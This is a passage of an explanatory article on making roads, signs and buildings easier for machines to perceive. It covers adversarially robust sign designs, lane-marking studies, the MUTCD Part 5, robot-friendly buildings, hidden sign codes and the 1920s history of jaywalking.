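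Yang then printed eight of the signs on paper boards and photographed each about 50 times, in different places, in different weather and at different times of day. Accuracy under the various attacks was 93 to 99 per cent, almost the same as in simulation. Yang does not describe sticking attack patches on the printed signs, so the test is better evidence that the coloured backgrounds still work when printed and photographed in daylight than that they defeat real stickers.

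### Cars that haven't learned the new signs

A road authority has to choose one set of signs for all makes of car. Shua and colleagues ran a separate search for each kind of network, so their results show that the method works with several networks, but not that one set of signs suits them all. They also trained new models on the finished signs, and under faint changes the robust accuracy of these models stayed within about 3 points of that of the original models. Another form of adversarial training scored 69.3 per cent with the new signs and 52.7 per cent with the old ones. A carmaker could probably benefit from the signs without using the model that helped to design them, as long as it trained its own model on them.

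Cars already on the road wouldn't have had that training. Their networks were trained on red stop signs, so a road authority that introduced multicoloured backgrounds would create a distribution shift. Neither sign study reports how well models trained only on the old signs recognise the new ones. If recognition is worse, the change could make older cars less safe for years. An authority would need to test this before putting up the first sign, and it could reject any design that existing systems recognise less reliably than the old signs.

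Salman and colleagues avoid retraining the network but need its weights, which carmakers keep secret. A city would have to optimise a patch on a public model and hope that it also worked in cars. Research on harmful patches suggests it might not. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and Becker (2024) used many detectors to test patches designed to hide objects. They warn that a patch designed on one network can't be relied on to work on another, though patches designed on larger models carried over better. Most of the stickers that Wang and colleagues designed on public models also failed on commercial cars.

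Helpful patches may carry over to other networks more easily than attacks do, because they only have to strengthen an answer the network is already likely to give, whereas an attack has to overturn it. The simulated vehicles hint at this, since Salman and colleagues report using ResNet-50 to shape the surfaces and ResNet-18 to classify them. But the two networks are very similar and were trained on the same photographs, and the researchers don't present the experiment as a test of transfer.

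A designer could also optimise one surface for several models at once by adding up their losses:

θ* = arg min over θ of Σₖ E[ Lₖ(fₖ(T(x, θ)), y) ]

where k runs over the models. Carmakers wouldn't have to publish their weights to help. Each could score a set of candidate designs on its own software and return only the results, though a search that has only scores to work with is slower.

### From close-ups to street scenes

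Yang and Shua's team both tested classifiers on pictures in which the sign was the main subject, so neither study shows whether a detector searching a whole street would find the new signs sooner or mistake fewer billboards for them. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier patch studies for ignoring real-world factors in digital tests. Its benchmark has more than 14,000 signs in real street images and adjusts each patch for the sign's position, angle and lighting. The same method could test designs meant to make signs easier to recognise.

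Close-ups also hide the effect of distance. With the car camera described earlier, a stop sign 100 metres away is about 12 pixels wide. A square patch covering 5 per cent of its face would be less than three pixels wide, too small to show most of the detail that the search had optimised. At 20 metres the patch would be about 13 pixels wide, but a car at 50 km/h needs more than 20 metres to stop, even with firm braking and a one-second reaction time.

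A three-by-three grid would work better than a ten-by-ten grid at 100 metres. Each of its squares would be about four pixels wide, while the colours of the ten-by-ten grid would blur together. Distant signs therefore need large areas of colour, which engineers also use in signs for people.

### Whether drivers could still read them

Yang didn't test whether people can read the coloured signs. Keeping the shape and lettering should help, but drivers also use the background colour, and a busy pattern could make the lettering harder to read from far away.

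Shua and colleagues did test people, recruiting 118 adults online and excluding ten whose accuracy was unusually low. Each participant studied a legend and then chose the meaning of 14 sign pictures from seven options. Average accuracy was 94 per cent for the ordinary signs, 93 per cent for those optimised against stickers and 90 per cent for those optimised against faint changes. The 1-point difference could easily be chance, but the 4-point difference was statistically significant and amounts to about two-thirds more errors (10 per cent of answers instead of 6).

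This was a fairly easy test, because drivers don't get a legend just before they meet a new sign, and they have to read it while moving. If more of the excluded people saw the new signs than the old ones, leaving them out also made the new signs look clearer than they are. The search also moved towards corners of colour space that include yellow and cyan, which contrast poorly with a white background. Shua and colleagues list colour blindness as a question for later research.

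Road authorities usually want more evidence than this before they change a sign. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Comprehension and Legibility of Selected Symbol Signs Phase IV* (2022) is part of a joint programme with states and local bodies that tests existing and proposed signs to support changes to the national manual. Legibility is separate from comprehension, because a driver can know what a symbol means and still be unable to make it out in time. A redesigned sign should therefore be compared with the old one on the distance at which drivers can read it, by day and at night. A design that let cars read a sign 20 metres sooner but drivers 20 metres later would be a poor choice where most vehicles still have human drivers.

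## Whether changes to roads and buildings help in practice

Lane markings offer the best test of whether adapting roads helps machines, because road crews already repaint them for drivers and most new cars have a camera for detecting them. Lane keeping assist steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 86 per cent of 2023 model-year vehicles in the United States came with it, up from 1.4 per cent of 2015 models.

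### Brightness and contrast

Road paint contains small glass beads that send light from headlights back towards the car. Retroreflectivity measures how strongly a marking does this, as its brightness in millicandelas per square metre for each lux of light that reaches it (mcd/m²/lx). The American manual of signs and markings, the MUTCD, sets a minimum of 50 on dry roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. The European Union Road Federation, an industry body, recommends 150 on dry roads and 35 on wet ones.

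These figures describe only the line, but a detector finds a line from the change in brightness at its edge, so the pavement matters just as much. Engineers often express the difference as Michelson contrast:

C = (Lₘ − L_b) / (Lₘ + L_b)

where Lₘ is the brightness of the marking and L_b is the brightness of the road beside it. A line with a brightness of 30 on dark asphalt with a brightness of 10 has a contrast of 0.5. A line with a brightness of 60 on pale concrete with a brightness of 50 has a contrast of only 0.09, so it is much harder to find although it is twice as bright. Painting black next to the white line fixes this without making the white any brighter. Retroreflectivity also matters much less by day, when most of the light comes from the sky and falls on the line and the road alike.

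Rain reduces contrast because water covers the beads and scatters the headlight beam away. Structured markings, unlike flat ordinary lines, have a raised texture that lets water drain off. *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure* (Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds on a closed test track in Austria with a rain simulator and a glare lamp. The researchers drove at 8 or 30 km/h with an open-source driver-assistance system and measured contrast in the system's video.

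| Conditions | Contrast, flat | Contrast, structured | Detection probability, flat | Detection probability, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dry | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Dusk, glare, dry | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Day, rain | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Dusk, glare, rain | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Night, glare, wet road | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

Across the five conditions, the correlation between contrast and detection was 0.85 for flat lines and 0.42 for structured ones. With only five points, even a correlation of 0.85 could plausibly be due to chance. On the dry stretch before the rain simulator, the correlation was negative for both kinds of line. Contrast therefore seems to matter mainly when it is very low.

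Certad and colleagues found no minimum contrast that a road authority could adopt. Earlier work had proposed a minimum Weber contrast of 2, which equals a Michelson contrast of 0.5. But on the dry stretch by day, the software detected flat lines with a probability of 0.88 at a Michelson contrast of only 0.25. The researchers think this is because the software also uses edges and other features of the road.

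They conclude that structured markings should be mandatory. Two of the four work for a supplier of marking materials, which gives them a commercial interest in this recommendation. Their table only partly supports it. Structured lines did much better on a wet road at night and somewhat better in daytime rain, but worse in rain with glare at dusk and slightly worse on dry roads.

### Worn lines, wide lines and exit ramps

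Drivers and cameras can both cope with fairly worn lane markings. Formosa, Quddus and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of lane marking quality*, drove an instrumented car on live motorways and then altered the lines at a closed motorway facility. The car's own lane-departure warning was accurate more than 95 per cent of the time when the lines had faded by half, but only 54 per cent when they had faded by three-quarters. Restoring the worse lines to half strength would therefore raise accuracy by about 41 percentage points, compared with fewer than five for making half-faded lines perfect. If other cars behave similarly, a road authority should spend on the worst lines first.

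The width of a lane line seems to matter less than how worn it is. Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues ran tests in Texas and Minnesota for *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness* (2024), including drives through 37 areas around Minneapolis in a Ford, a Tesla and two Toyotas, all 2022 models. They also used a Mobileye camera that reports how far ahead it can follow a line. On open roads, the camera followed 4-inch and 6-inch lines for similar distances. On a closed course in Texas, the wider lines did about as well as the narrower ones at night and worse by day, which the researchers hadn't expected. At a test site in Minnesota, repainting an old 4-inch line at the same width substantially improved detection.

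Pike and colleagues recommend 6-inch lines, though they call the evidence from cameras inconclusive. They expect the extra width to help once the paint wears, but they had no worn 6-inch lines to test.

Their clearest finding was that a dotted line across the opening of an exit ramp significantly improved how well the cars held their lane. The edge line curves away with the ramp, and a car that follows it may leave the road too. The dotted line continues straight, which gives the camera another line to follow. A dotted line past left-turn bays had no significant effect. Most of the unwanted behaviour happened at ramps and turn bays, where cars often drifted towards the opening or drove into it if there was no dotted line.

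Road markings that help drivers can mislead machine vision in cars. Dotted lines guide turning drivers through large junctions, but some of the cars going straight tried to follow them. Pike and colleagues suggest leaving a gap in these lines where they cross the lanes for through traffic.

They also studied the dashes between lanes. Minnesota usually paints 10-foot dashes with 40-foot gaps, so paint covers 20 per cent of the length. They recommend 12.5-foot dashes with 37.5-foot gaps, which raises this to 25 per cent. The Mobileye camera followed lines further when there was more paint, but the four cars drove normally with every pattern. Better detection doesn't always change how a car drives, especially if its camera could already follow the line well enough.

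*Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut* (Shaon, Orlova and Jackson, 2024) found no apparent benefit from better road markings. The researchers measured lines on public roads before and after repainting, while Consumer Reports drove eight production cars over them. They could compare only five of the cars because of low-resolution video, positioning errors and changes to the construction schedule. Detection had no apparent relationship with the lines' retroreflectivity, width, colour or contrast. The cars reliably detected lines as narrow as 3 inches and tended to detect ones with a retroreflectivity of only 50 to 100.

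The failures had more to do with layout than with the condition of the paint. Some cars lost the line where it changed from yellow to white or from solid to dashed, and others mistook a pavement joint or a raised kerb for a line. A more consistent layout might fix these errors, but repainting the same layout would not.

These results are compatible with those of Formosa and colleagues if most lines in Connecticut were good enough before repainting. *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles*, from Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, reports that an Australian project combining road and track trials did find that contrast was critical, and that the width and continuity of lines also affected detection. The Connecticut study has another weakness, because it relied on the dashboard display, which can show a line that the car no longer detects.

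### When the dashboard does not warn

Yang and colleagues tested the dashboard display itself, using 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of recordings from a collection of difficult driving. The recordings covered 13 car models from three manufacturers. For each second, they had the lane status shown to the driver, the steering force the driver applied, and the confidence of a separate camera system watching the same road.

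Nobody had recorded whether the lines were really readable in each second, so the researchers had to infer it. They treated each of the three signals as an imperfect test for the same hidden state, degraded visibility of the lines. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three signals indicate trouble is

π·s₁·s₂·s₃ + (1 − π)·f₁·f₂·f₃

where π is the share of seconds with degraded visibility, each s is the chance that a signal indicates trouble when it exists, and each f is the chance of a false alarm. Similar formulas cover the other seven combinations of signals. There are seven unknowns, and the frequencies of the eight combinations supply seven independent numbers, so software can estimate them all without knowing the truth.

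The method estimated that visibility was degraded 13 per cent of the time. The dashboards reported this in only 47 per cent of those seconds, while the separate camera's confidence was low in 80 per cent of them. The data aren't enough to determine whether the errors are independent, and two cameras facing the same glare may well fail together. When the researchers assumed various amounts of overlap between the errors, the 47 per cent figure fell to between 39 and 45 per cent, so the main result holds.

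| | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda (one model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds that the dashboard reported | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Periods of low camera confidence with no report at all | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Time with "not detected" shown, clear lines | 31% | 14% | 5% |
| Time with "not detected" shown, faded lines | 21% | 23% | 9% |

The Toyotas' displays indicated trouble less often on faded lines than on clear ones, so the display is a poor measure of paint quality. The model of car predicted what the display showed much better than road conditions did. The brands were also driven in different places, so the table doesn't rank them fairly. But Honda's figures suggest that more complete warnings are possible with existing technology.

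In most of the seconds when the dashboard failed to warn, the driver was already steering, usually round a sharp turn. The more dangerous cases, when the car was steering, totalled 48 seconds per hour. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 per cent more than when the display and the separate camera both showed that the line was visible. The car moved sideways by more than 50 centimetres in 46 per cent of the dangerous cases, compared with 6 per cent when both showed the line. Some of this movement may be measurement error, because the position data came from the same camera that was not working well, though the difference was just as large on clear markings.

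About 37 per cent of these dangerous seconds (187 of 500) occurred where the markings were clear. New paint could not have prevented those, but a more accurate display would at least have alerted the driver to take over.

### What the American manual asks for

In December 2023 the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) published the 11th edition of the MUTCD with a new Part 5 on automated vehicles. Maryland Department of Transportation (2024) calls the manual the first US regulatory standards document to offer guidance on preparing roads for such vehicles. The wording below comes from the version that Texas adopted, TxDOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025). For markings, it says that agencies wishing to accommodate these vehicles should consider:

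- ordinary lines and edge lines at least 6 inches wide;
- dotted extensions of the edge line along all entrance and exit ramps, extra lanes and tapers;
- chevrons in the painted triangle where an exit ramp splits from the road;
- contrast markings on light-coloured pavement;
- dashes and gaps of uniform length;
- raised studs only in addition to painted lines, never instead of them.

Part 5 states that it doesn't require agencies to use its provisions. Much of it recommends consistency and maintenance, such as removing old lines at roadworks, which would also help human drivers. It also recommends making clear which lane a sign applies to. This would help with an ambiguous sign like the one at the forked junction.

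A few suggestions mainly help machines. LED traffic lights flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure can catch the lamp while it is dark. Part 5 therefore advises agencies to consider the refresh rate of LED signals and electronic signs.

The section on signs also requires that any code an agency puts on a sign for machines to scan be invisible to people and not make the sign any harder for them to recognise. This rules out the coarse black and white code that could have identified a stop sign at 100 metres. An agency could use ink that shows up only in infrared, but most of the cameras already in cars could not read it, because an ordinary colour camera records roughly the same light as the eye. The manual's standard colours would also be an obstacle to using the coloured sign backgrounds that researchers have optimised.

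States had to adopt the new manual by 18 January 2026. Texas published its edition in November 2025, and Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026) is dated the day of the deadline. Both contain Part 5, as does Wisconsin's manual. States can adopt this chapter of advice without repainting any roads, so the number that have adopted it is little evidence of how far roads have changed. The advice may change again, because in 2026 a committee considered further proposals from NCHRP 1140, a report from the national highway research programme.

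### Costs, upkeep and the benefit to drivers

In 2020 the FHWA proposed making 6-inch lines compulsory on freeways, ramps and all other roads with speed limits above 40 mph. According to Pike and colleagues, highway agencies objected that they would have to pay for the extra width every time they resurfaced or repainted a road, and some said they might stop marking roads where lines were optional. Commenters also doubted that research supported such a broad rule. The FHWA dropped the requirement but kept a compulsory dotted line across exit ramps.

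A 6-inch line takes 50 per cent more paint than a 4-inch one of the same thickness, although the cost of the crew and the lane closure need not rise as much. Changing the spacing of dashes can be harder. MnDOT's *Preparing Roads for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that Anoka County in Minnesota could widen lines on existing roads, but that new spacing might be affordable only on new surfaces. On an old surface, the new dashes would not line up with the old ones, so crews would have to remove the old paint. The scars could look like lines to a camera.

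Whether the benefit to human drivers alone would justify wider edge lines depends on the road. The FHWA says that widening them from 4 to 6 inches improves safety where vehicles have a history of running off the road. In a separate study, Minnesota drivers also preferred 6-inch lines. This supports widening lines at dangerous bends, but not necessarily on every road. The camera tests add little to the case while the paint is in good condition.

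Replacing badly worn lines is easier to justify, because people and cars with lane keeping assist need to see them too. Dotted lines across exit ramps probably help some drivers in fog or on unfamiliar roads, but the best evidence for them comes from cars. Some evidence for wide lines needs more caution. Shaon and colleagues describe tests in which 6-inch tape improved detection on wet roads by day, but the American Traffic Safety Services Association, a trade body whose members include makers of road markings, sponsored the tests.

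To repaint the worst lines first, a road authority has to find them, and inspectors usually do this by hand. In *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video*, Chowdhury, Yeruvasu and colleagues (2026) used a phone on a windscreen to collect 63,839 location-tagged images in South Texas. They scored each image for the contrast and continuity of its lines. On 50 images that people had also ranked, the continuity score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ranking. The phone recorded only in daylight, so the method doesn't measure how well the lines reflect headlights.

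Grading the condition of road markings is harder than detecting them. In *Comparative Analysis of Advanced AI-based Object Detection Models*, Antariksa, Das and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to sort New Jersey's markings into good, moderate and poor. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, their preferred model reached 0.82 for good lines but only 0.27 for moderate lines and 0.42 for poor ones, which an authority most needs to find. Inspectors could use a cheap survey of this kind to decide where to look, but it couldn't yet replace them.

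### A binding but vague European rule

Directive 2019/1936, which amended the European Union's road safety rules, requires member states to give "specific attention" to whether drivers and driver-assistance systems can read and detect markings and signs. It covers motorways, other primary roads and the main trans-European network, and governments had until December 2021 to put it into national law.

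The duty is binding, unlike the advice in Part 5, but it doesn't specify a line width, contrast or level of retroreflectivity. Under the directive, a group of national experts had to assess whether common specifications would be worthwhile, taking maintenance costs into account, and the European Commission may adopt them. Without such numbers, a country can comply by considering machines in its procedures, even if it then changes very little. Certad and colleagues complained in 2024 that authorities still often neglected road markings, even though the EU had made lane keeping assist compulsory in new cars.

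### Roads that send messages

A radio transmitter at a junction can send a car the colour of the traffic light and the number of seconds until it changes. The message still arrives if a lorry blocks the car's view or the sun is behind the signal. Part 5 describes such links as a complement to a car's own recognition of traffic lights, roadworks and railway crossings. At a railway crossing, the link could also warn the car of a train that no camera can see yet.

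In 2024 China's government chose 20 cities and groups of cities for pilots of "vehicle-road-cloud integration". Cameras, radar and other roadside sensors monitor the traffic, computers combine their data, and a radio network sends the results to vehicles. Press reports that year put the planned budgets at about 10 billion yuan in Beijing and 17 billion in Wuhan. These figures don't measure how many cars use the messages or how many crashes the equipment prevents.

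A roadside transmitter helps only cars with receivers, so if 5 per cent have them, it helps one passing car in 20. Messages between cars help even less often at first, because both cars need the equipment. If 5 per cent of cars have it, only one meeting in 400 would involve two equipped cars. Cities therefore gain little from installing transmitters until carmakers fit receivers, which carmakers have little reason to do until many cities have transmitters.

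Critics in China argue that capable cars don't need the equipment. A car needs good vision anyway for places without it, as with machine-readable stop signs, so a message about a red light mostly repeats what the car's cameras already detect. This objection is persuasive for signs, lanes and clearly visible lights. It is weaker for a child hidden behind a parked bus, because even better cameras on the car couldn't see through the bus, whereas a sensor across the street may have a clear view. A city with a limited budget could test whether sensors help by installing them at a few junctions that have poor sight lines and comparing these with similar unequipped junctions nearby.

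### Robot-friendly buildings in Japan

Japan's economy ministry promotes a "robot-friendly environment" in offices, hotels, shops and other buildings. Much of the work concerns lifts and security doors. Most delivery robots have no arm to press a button or hold up a pass, so they cannot use these lifts and doors even if they recognise them perfectly.

The programme's answer is a common way for robots and building equipment to exchange messages. A robot that needs a lift goes through roughly these steps:

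1. It sends a request with its present floor and its destination.
2. The lift's controller assigns a car and tells the robot when the doors are open.
3. The robot drives in and reports that it is inside.
4. The controller closes the doors, takes the car to the right floor and holds the doors open until the robot reports that it has left.

A security door works in a similar way. With a shared standard, a robot's maker doesn't have to write new software for every brand of lift, and an owner can buy robots from several makers. The robot no longer has to find a button, read a floor number or work out whether a door is about to close, even though its vision hasn't improved. By contrast, the humanoid Alex had to locate a door with its cameras and open it with its hands.

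Small improvements in reliability add up over a whole trip. Suppose a delivery involves two lift rides and three doors. If the robot has a 95 per cent chance of getting through each one, it completes only 77 per cent of its deliveries without help. If messages raise that chance to 99.9 per cent, it completes 99.5 per cent. Most of the remaining failures would then happen in the corridors between the doors.

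Guidelines on the physical building give advice on steps, gaps and slopes in the floor and on the width of passages, which helps a robot move. A wheel can catch on a gap even when the camera has measured it correctly. Their advice on glass and lighting helps the robot perceive its surroundings, because clear panes and strong sunlight can stop its sensors from working properly. An owner who wants fewer collisions needs to know whether the robot has trouble moving or perceiving, since a wider corridor won't help it detect a glass wall.

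The evidence for adapting lifts and doors is fairly direct, because a robot without an arm can't use them unless a person or the building helps. The effect of the advice on glass and lighting is harder to judge without a count of errors before and after the change. An owner could measure the effect of marks on glass by covering them for half of the robot's trips and comparing the error rates.

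## What machine-readable surroundings ask of people

Tape on a glass door helps robots and requires almost nothing of people, who can see it and may walk into the glass less often. Some adaptations require more. People can't check a code that only machines can read, and a street arranged for easy detection may work only if people change how they walk.

### A hidden code on a speed limit sign

Drivers check ordinary road signs just by using them. If a crew puts up the wrong number on a busy road, hundreds of people see it within the hour and some may complain. Nobody would see a mistake in a code printed in infrared ink. But a hidden code has the advantage of leaving the visible sign unchanged. One set of machine-friendly German pictograms made people 4 percentage points less accurate, and the American manual avoids that problem by requiring any such code to be invisible.

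Suppose a road authority lowers a limit from 80 to 50 km/h because a school has opened. A crew changes the number on the sign but leaves the old machine-readable code in place. Human drivers slow down, but a driverless car that follows the code continues at 80. A child steps out 28 metres ahead. With a one-second reaction and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h stops just in time. A car at 80 km/h is still doing about 73 km/h when it reaches the child.

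If a speed sign shows 50 but carries an invisible code that machines read as 80, the visible 50 should bind both human-driven and self-driving cars. Traffic law generally enforces a sign only if an ordinarily attentive driver could have seen it, so the invisible 80 couldn't change the limit for people. A legislature could give the code legal force for machines, but the road would then have two limits.

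Liability is less clear, because the authority left a wrong code in place and the carmaker let that code override a number the car's camera could read. With driver assistance, the person at the wheel would normally be responsible as well. For driverless cars, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, makes an authorised company responsible for how the car drives. That company might try to recover its losses from the authority, but it would need a stored record of the code, because witnesses couldn't have seen it.

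Inspectors with scanners would probably find such errors slowly. If one sign in 1,000 has the wrong code, an inspector who checks 500 signs at random has a 61 per cent chance of finding none. Cars could do better by reading both the number and the code and reporting any mismatch. When the two differ, a car could obey the lower limit, but this isn't always safe, since a car that drops to 30 on a fast road for no visible reason may be hit from behind.

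With that rule, the code works as an error check, like the last digit of a bar code. But the car still has to read the visible number, so a hidden code, like one on a stop sign, is worth adding mainly if it carries extra information.

Removing the visible sign would be a much bigger step. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi describes settings, such as parts of the financial markets, where machine-readable data are sometimes the only data and software acts on them in fractions of a second. If a road's signs were readable only by machines, people couldn't find out the rules without a device.

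### Asking pedestrians to adjust

In 2018, a few months after Uber's car killed the pedestrian in Tempe, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng suggested that people should adjust to self-driving cars. "What we tell people is, 'Please be lawful and please be considerate,'" he said (Los Angeles Times, 2018). The newspaper took this to mean no jaywalking, which is crossing a street away from a crosswalk or against a signal. Ng had a financial interest in self-driving cars, because his fund invested in Drive.ai, a start-up in the field that his wife had co-founded.

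Ng argued that people have always adapted to new transport. They learned not to stand on railway tracks, and drivers learned to take care around school buses because children may run out. But the school bus example weakens his argument, because those drivers are making allowances for children on foot, while Ng was asking people on foot to make allowances for cars.

*Self-driving cars are here*, Ng's own account of the plan, put more of the burden on the company. In it, Ng announced that Drive.ai would run a service in a limited area of Frisco, Texas. The company painted its cars bright orange so people would recognise them, and fitted outside panels because a driverless car can't make eye contact. It also planned to teach local people how the cars behave. Ng wrote that no developer had a realistic plan for reliably reading a construction worker's hand signals, so the company would find another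 way for workers to contact its staff. That is a reasonable precaution for a few known building sites, but it would be hard to arrange for every road crew in a country.

Two well-known researchers objected. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told the newspaper that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts", and that trains already provided the separation if safety required keeping the cars away from everyone else. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was responding to a different interview, where a reporter asked Ng whether a car could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many developers' cars could handle one on a crosswalk, but said it was better to work with government to ask people to be lawful and considerate.

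In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, Brooks replied that if asking could change everyone's behaviour, governments should ask immediately and prevent the roughly 35,000 deaths a year on American roads. People still drive drunk even though it is illegal. He also pointed out that driverless trains usually run behind glass walls and doors because their operators don't rely on passengers to stay off the track.

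Answering a reader, Brooks wrote that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, over decades. He objected to the industry's promise that cars would fit into existing streets within a few years. Uber and Waymo apparently saw the same difficulty, since both told the newspaper that they aimed to handle the world as it is.

The best evidence that education helps is weak. Maya Pindeus, whose company models pedestrian behaviour, compared it to campaigns that Germany and Austria ran in the 1960s. Pedestrian deaths in Germany fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. But cars, roads, speed limits and medical care also changed in that time, so the figures don't show how much the campaigns contributed.

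In most American states, an ordinary junction counts as a crosswalk even if nobody has painted one, so people can legally cross where there are no stripes for the software to detect. Waymo's later record suggests that good self-driving cars don't need people to keep to marked crossings. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, on streets where people still cross where they like.

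Some researchers have tried equipping the people outside the car. Streetsblog's *Self-Driving Cars Should Accommodate People, Not the Other Way Around* (2017) describes a bicycle loaded with instruments that could warn nearby cars where it was heading. Its developer, Anthony Rowe of Carnegie Mellon University, admitted that he wouldn't want to ride it every day and hoped a phone could eventually do the job. A phone might help a car detect a cyclist behind a lorry, but if developers came to depend on phones, the street would become more dangerous for anyone whose battery had run out.

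### How cars took over the street

Critics of Ng often point to the 1920s, when American pedestrians did have to adjust to a new vehicle. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) reports that in 1920 most city people still thought of the street as a public space for walkers, streetcar passengers and children at play. Judges usually agreed with them. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was 10 mph, and many people thought a driver who went faster than a horse was to blame for whatever happened.

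The car industry became alarmed in 1923, when more than 10 per cent of the population of Cincinnati signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that shut off the engine at 25 mph. Car interests ran a well-funded campaign against it and won the vote easily. But they learned from the episode, Norton argues, that they had to change people's idea of what a street was for.

The car industry found ridicule more effective than fines. A "jay" was an ignorant person from the countryside, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. During safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed offenders cards explaining the word, and in a New York parade a slow Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. The industry did a great deal to spread the idea of jaywalking, but it didn't invent the offence. Kansas City had arrested jaywalkers in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter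 Norton*.

A carmakers' association also changed how newspapers reported crashes. It gave reporters blank accident forms, collected the answers and sent its own statistics back to the papers. Before any forms came back, George Graham, who ran the scheme, had announced that pedestrians were at fault in most cases. Within months, a New York traffic magistrate noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents.

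In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that confined pedestrians downtown to crosswalks and made them obey signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations explained the rules. Police then whistled at offenders, who usually went back to the kerb in embarrassment. Cities across the country copied the code. Norton argues that engineers could rebuild cities for fast traffic only after this change in attitudes.

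### Comparing the 1920s with driverless cars

The history supports one of the critics' fears. In the 1920s, cars couldn't travel fast among people without killing them, and carmakers turned that limitation into a duty for everyone else. A city that told people to cross only where software predicts they will would likewise turn the software's limitation into a duty for pedestrians. A crash elsewhere would then look like the pedestrian's fault, even if a better detector would have prevented it.

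In the 1920s people gave way because drivers might not stop, but a cautious driverless car does stop. A post from the University of Richmond suggests that with such cars "jaywalking" could become simply "walking". Scientific American's *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident* also predicts a far less bloody change this time. Some places have already relaxed their jaywalking laws for other reasons. Since 2023, police in California have been able to stop people for jaywalking only if there is an immediate danger of a collision, and in 2024 New York City passed a law legalising it.

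Cautious cars could also give their operators a reason to want pedestrians off the road. If people step out at random, 30 a minute, and each takes six seconds to cross, the road is clear only 5 per cent of the time, and a car that always yields would hardly move. In 2018, people repeatedly stepped in front of Waymo's cars as a prank. An operator that lost enough time this way might ask the city for fences or stricter crossing rules. The city could refuse, or decide that a shopping street with 30 people a minute crossing it should not carry through traffic.

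### Who pays, and for how long

In Los Angeles, the automobile club paid for crossings and signs against jaywalking, while the public paid for pedestrian tunnels near schools. The club proposed the bond that funded the tunnels, voters approved it, and the club then chose the first 40 sites. The tunnels protected children but also sped up the traffic above, so drivers benefited from public money that their own club had helped to direct.

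Taxpayers don't have to fund machine-readable roads, because the companies that use them could share the cost. People who want public funding can argue that governments already pay for signs and lines, and that one company has little reason to pay for a mark its competitors can use too. That is a good argument for a shared standard, but a mileage charge could pay for it. Suppose a city adds hidden codes to 20,000 signs at $50 each, and the codes last ten years. If 500 driverless cars each cover 50,000 miles a year, a charge of 0.4 cents a mile would cover the annual cost of $100,000. If operators wouldn't accept even that, the codes probably aren't worth much to them. Public funding is easier to justify for repainting worn lines, because every driver uses them.

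Spending on lines could still favour richer districts, where more people own new cars with lane keeping. But the test by Formosa and colleagues suggests that worn lines should come first, even if a city counts only the benefit to those cars. In a poor district, 20 cars in 100 might have the system and the lines might have faded by three-quarters. In a rich one, 60 cars in 100 might have it and the lines might have faded by half. Restoring the poor district's lines to half strength would raise accuracy by about 41 percentage points, so about eight more cars in every 100 would give an accurate warning at a given moment. Fully restoring the rich district's lines would add three at most. The accuracy figures come from one car, so a city should treat this as a reason to survey its lines, not as a forecast.

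A standard can also outlast the technology it was meant for. If signs last 12 years and a city replaces them as they wear out, only a quarter will have the new design after three years. By then, carmakers may have replaced the neural network whose weights were used to create that design. A mark that gives factual information, such as a lane number, is more likely to remain useful because carmakers can train any later model to read it.

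An expensive example began in 1999, when the US communications regulator reserved a radio band for messages between vehicles and roads. Public agencies later installed transmitters for a standard called DSRC, but few carmakers fitted receivers. In 2020 the regulator gave more than half the band to Wi-Fi and the rest to a rival standard, so the agencies would have to replace their equipment or switch it off.

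Private partners can disappear even sooner. Drive.ai shut down in 2019, about a year after it began asking people in Frisco to learn how its orange cars behaved. A city could require a company to pay a deposit to cover the removal of any special equipment if the company leaves.

### Step-free floors and clearer lines

Supporters of adaptation often say that people gain from it too. A step-free floor is the most convincing example, because neither a wheelchair nor a delivery robot can easily climb a step. Wheelchair users benefit whether or not robots use the building, and the building's owner can measure the benefit by counting the rooms those users can reach before and after the work.

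Removing kerbs doesn't help everyone equally. Many blind people use a kerb to find the edge of the road with a cane, so its removal can endanger them unless builders add textured paving. Robots can also take up the space that people gained. In 2019 a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh reported that a delivery robot waiting on a kerb ramp had left her stuck in the road, and the university running the trial suspended it. An owner who claims that the change helps people as well as robots should therefore check access again once the robots are running.

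Evidence that clearer lines help people has to come from crashes or from how well people can read the road, since a camera's detection rate measures neither. According to the FHWA, there is such evidence for wider edge lines on roads where vehicles often run off. Elsewhere, a very clear line might encourage people to drive faster, which could cancel some of the benefit. A city can find out by comparing speeds and crashes on repainted roads with those on similar roads it has left alone.

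### Surroundings that leave room for choice

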